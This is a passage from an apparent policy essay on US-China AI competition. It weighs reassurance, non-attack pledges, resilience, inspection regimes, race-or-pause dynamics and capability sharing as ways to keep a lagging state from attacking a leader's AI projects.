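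The best argument for trying to reassure a rival is that partial reassurance can be enough. Patell and Guest point out that rivals will be unsure whether a decisive lead is possible, whether the United States will get one and whether it would misuse it. They may also expect to catch up eventually. Suppose the laggard in the example, with fighting costs of 1, sees a 20 percent chance that it will lose everything tomorrow and an 80 percent chance that the balance will stay even. Waiting is then worth at most 1 + 0.8 × 4, or 4.2, which is less than the 4.5 it gets by fighting. If reassurance cuts the chance of disaster to 10 percent, waiting is worth up to 4.6. Imperfect promises could therefore persuade a laggard that is close to undecided to wait, but they would do little to sway one that was sure it would lose everything.

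### Pledges, resilience and buying time

Mazarr combines a limit on acts with measures that would make the limit easier to keep. The United States and China would formally pledge not to attack each other's AI progress. They would also show restraint in using new capabilities, and might work together against shared dangers such as AI-designed biological weapons. He recommends that the United States gather better intelligence on other countries' AI, keep investing so that it never falls far behind, and make both its AI industry and its society harder to disrupt. He calls the result Resilient Equilibrium. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also emphasize resilience, and would not try to restrict the pace of AI progress.

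Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for pledges alone to solve the problem. He intends the other parts of his plan to help by keeping the gap between them small and making an attack less rewarding. That is sensible if both sides start roughly level. But if one is already ahead, both will have to keep racing to avoid falling behind, and a pledge not to attack won't slow them.

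Resilience can also provoke the attack it is meant to prevent. If the leader starts moving its data centers underground, the laggard can see that it will soon be unable to stop the project, and may be tempted to attack now. The leader would do better to harden its sites slowly, or early, while the gap is small. Delaney notes that people who want threats of sabotage to keep working should favor nearly the reverse of resilience, with data centers in remote places and security short of the highest level, so that an attack would be easier and kill fewer people.

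Another design treats a limit on acts as a first stage. Both sides would refrain from missile strikes and sabotage while their experts developed tests and inspections good enough for a negotiated limit on capability. This would use the main advantage of a limit on acts, which is that rivals can adopt it before they can measure each other's systems. Miles Brundage, also writing in the Perry World House collection, sees an important difference between striking a rival out of general fear and threatening one that has violated a well-defined safety standard. Inspectors could eventually provide evidence of such a violation.

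But delay favors the leader. A government pulling ahead can negotiate for years while its rival keeps its side of the bargain. The plan would work better if the leader also slowed down during the talks, so that waiting didn't weaken the laggard. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models two states that each choose whether to race or pause, and treats the size of the gap between them as essential. The leader may be able to pause from a position of strength, while the laggard is tempted to cut corners. This suggests that the leader is better placed to pause first, but it would need some confidence that its rival wouldn't use the pause to overtake it.

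In the same Perry World House collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for example by requiring the two to run on different hardware. A laggard could then see more easily whether its rival was turning a lead into weapons. That would help almost any of these designs, but the cartel would have to negotiate the standards, and a civilian system could still invent weapons for others to build.

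Fearon suggests a more direct solution. A rising state may gain by giving away some of its new strength, since keeping all of it could provoke a war. European powers once did something similar by letting their rivals make compensating gains in territory. In the example with fighting costs of 1, if the leader shared enough technology to raise the laggard's chance of winning tomorrow from 40 to 45 percent, the laggard would no longer do better by fighting, and the leader would still have the better odds. In AI, the leader could share chips or access to a strong model.

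The United States has instead tightened chip controls and accused Chinese companies of distilling American models. Distillation somewhat narrows the American lead without Washington's consent, so efforts to stop it could make Beijing more afraid of what American laboratories are building.
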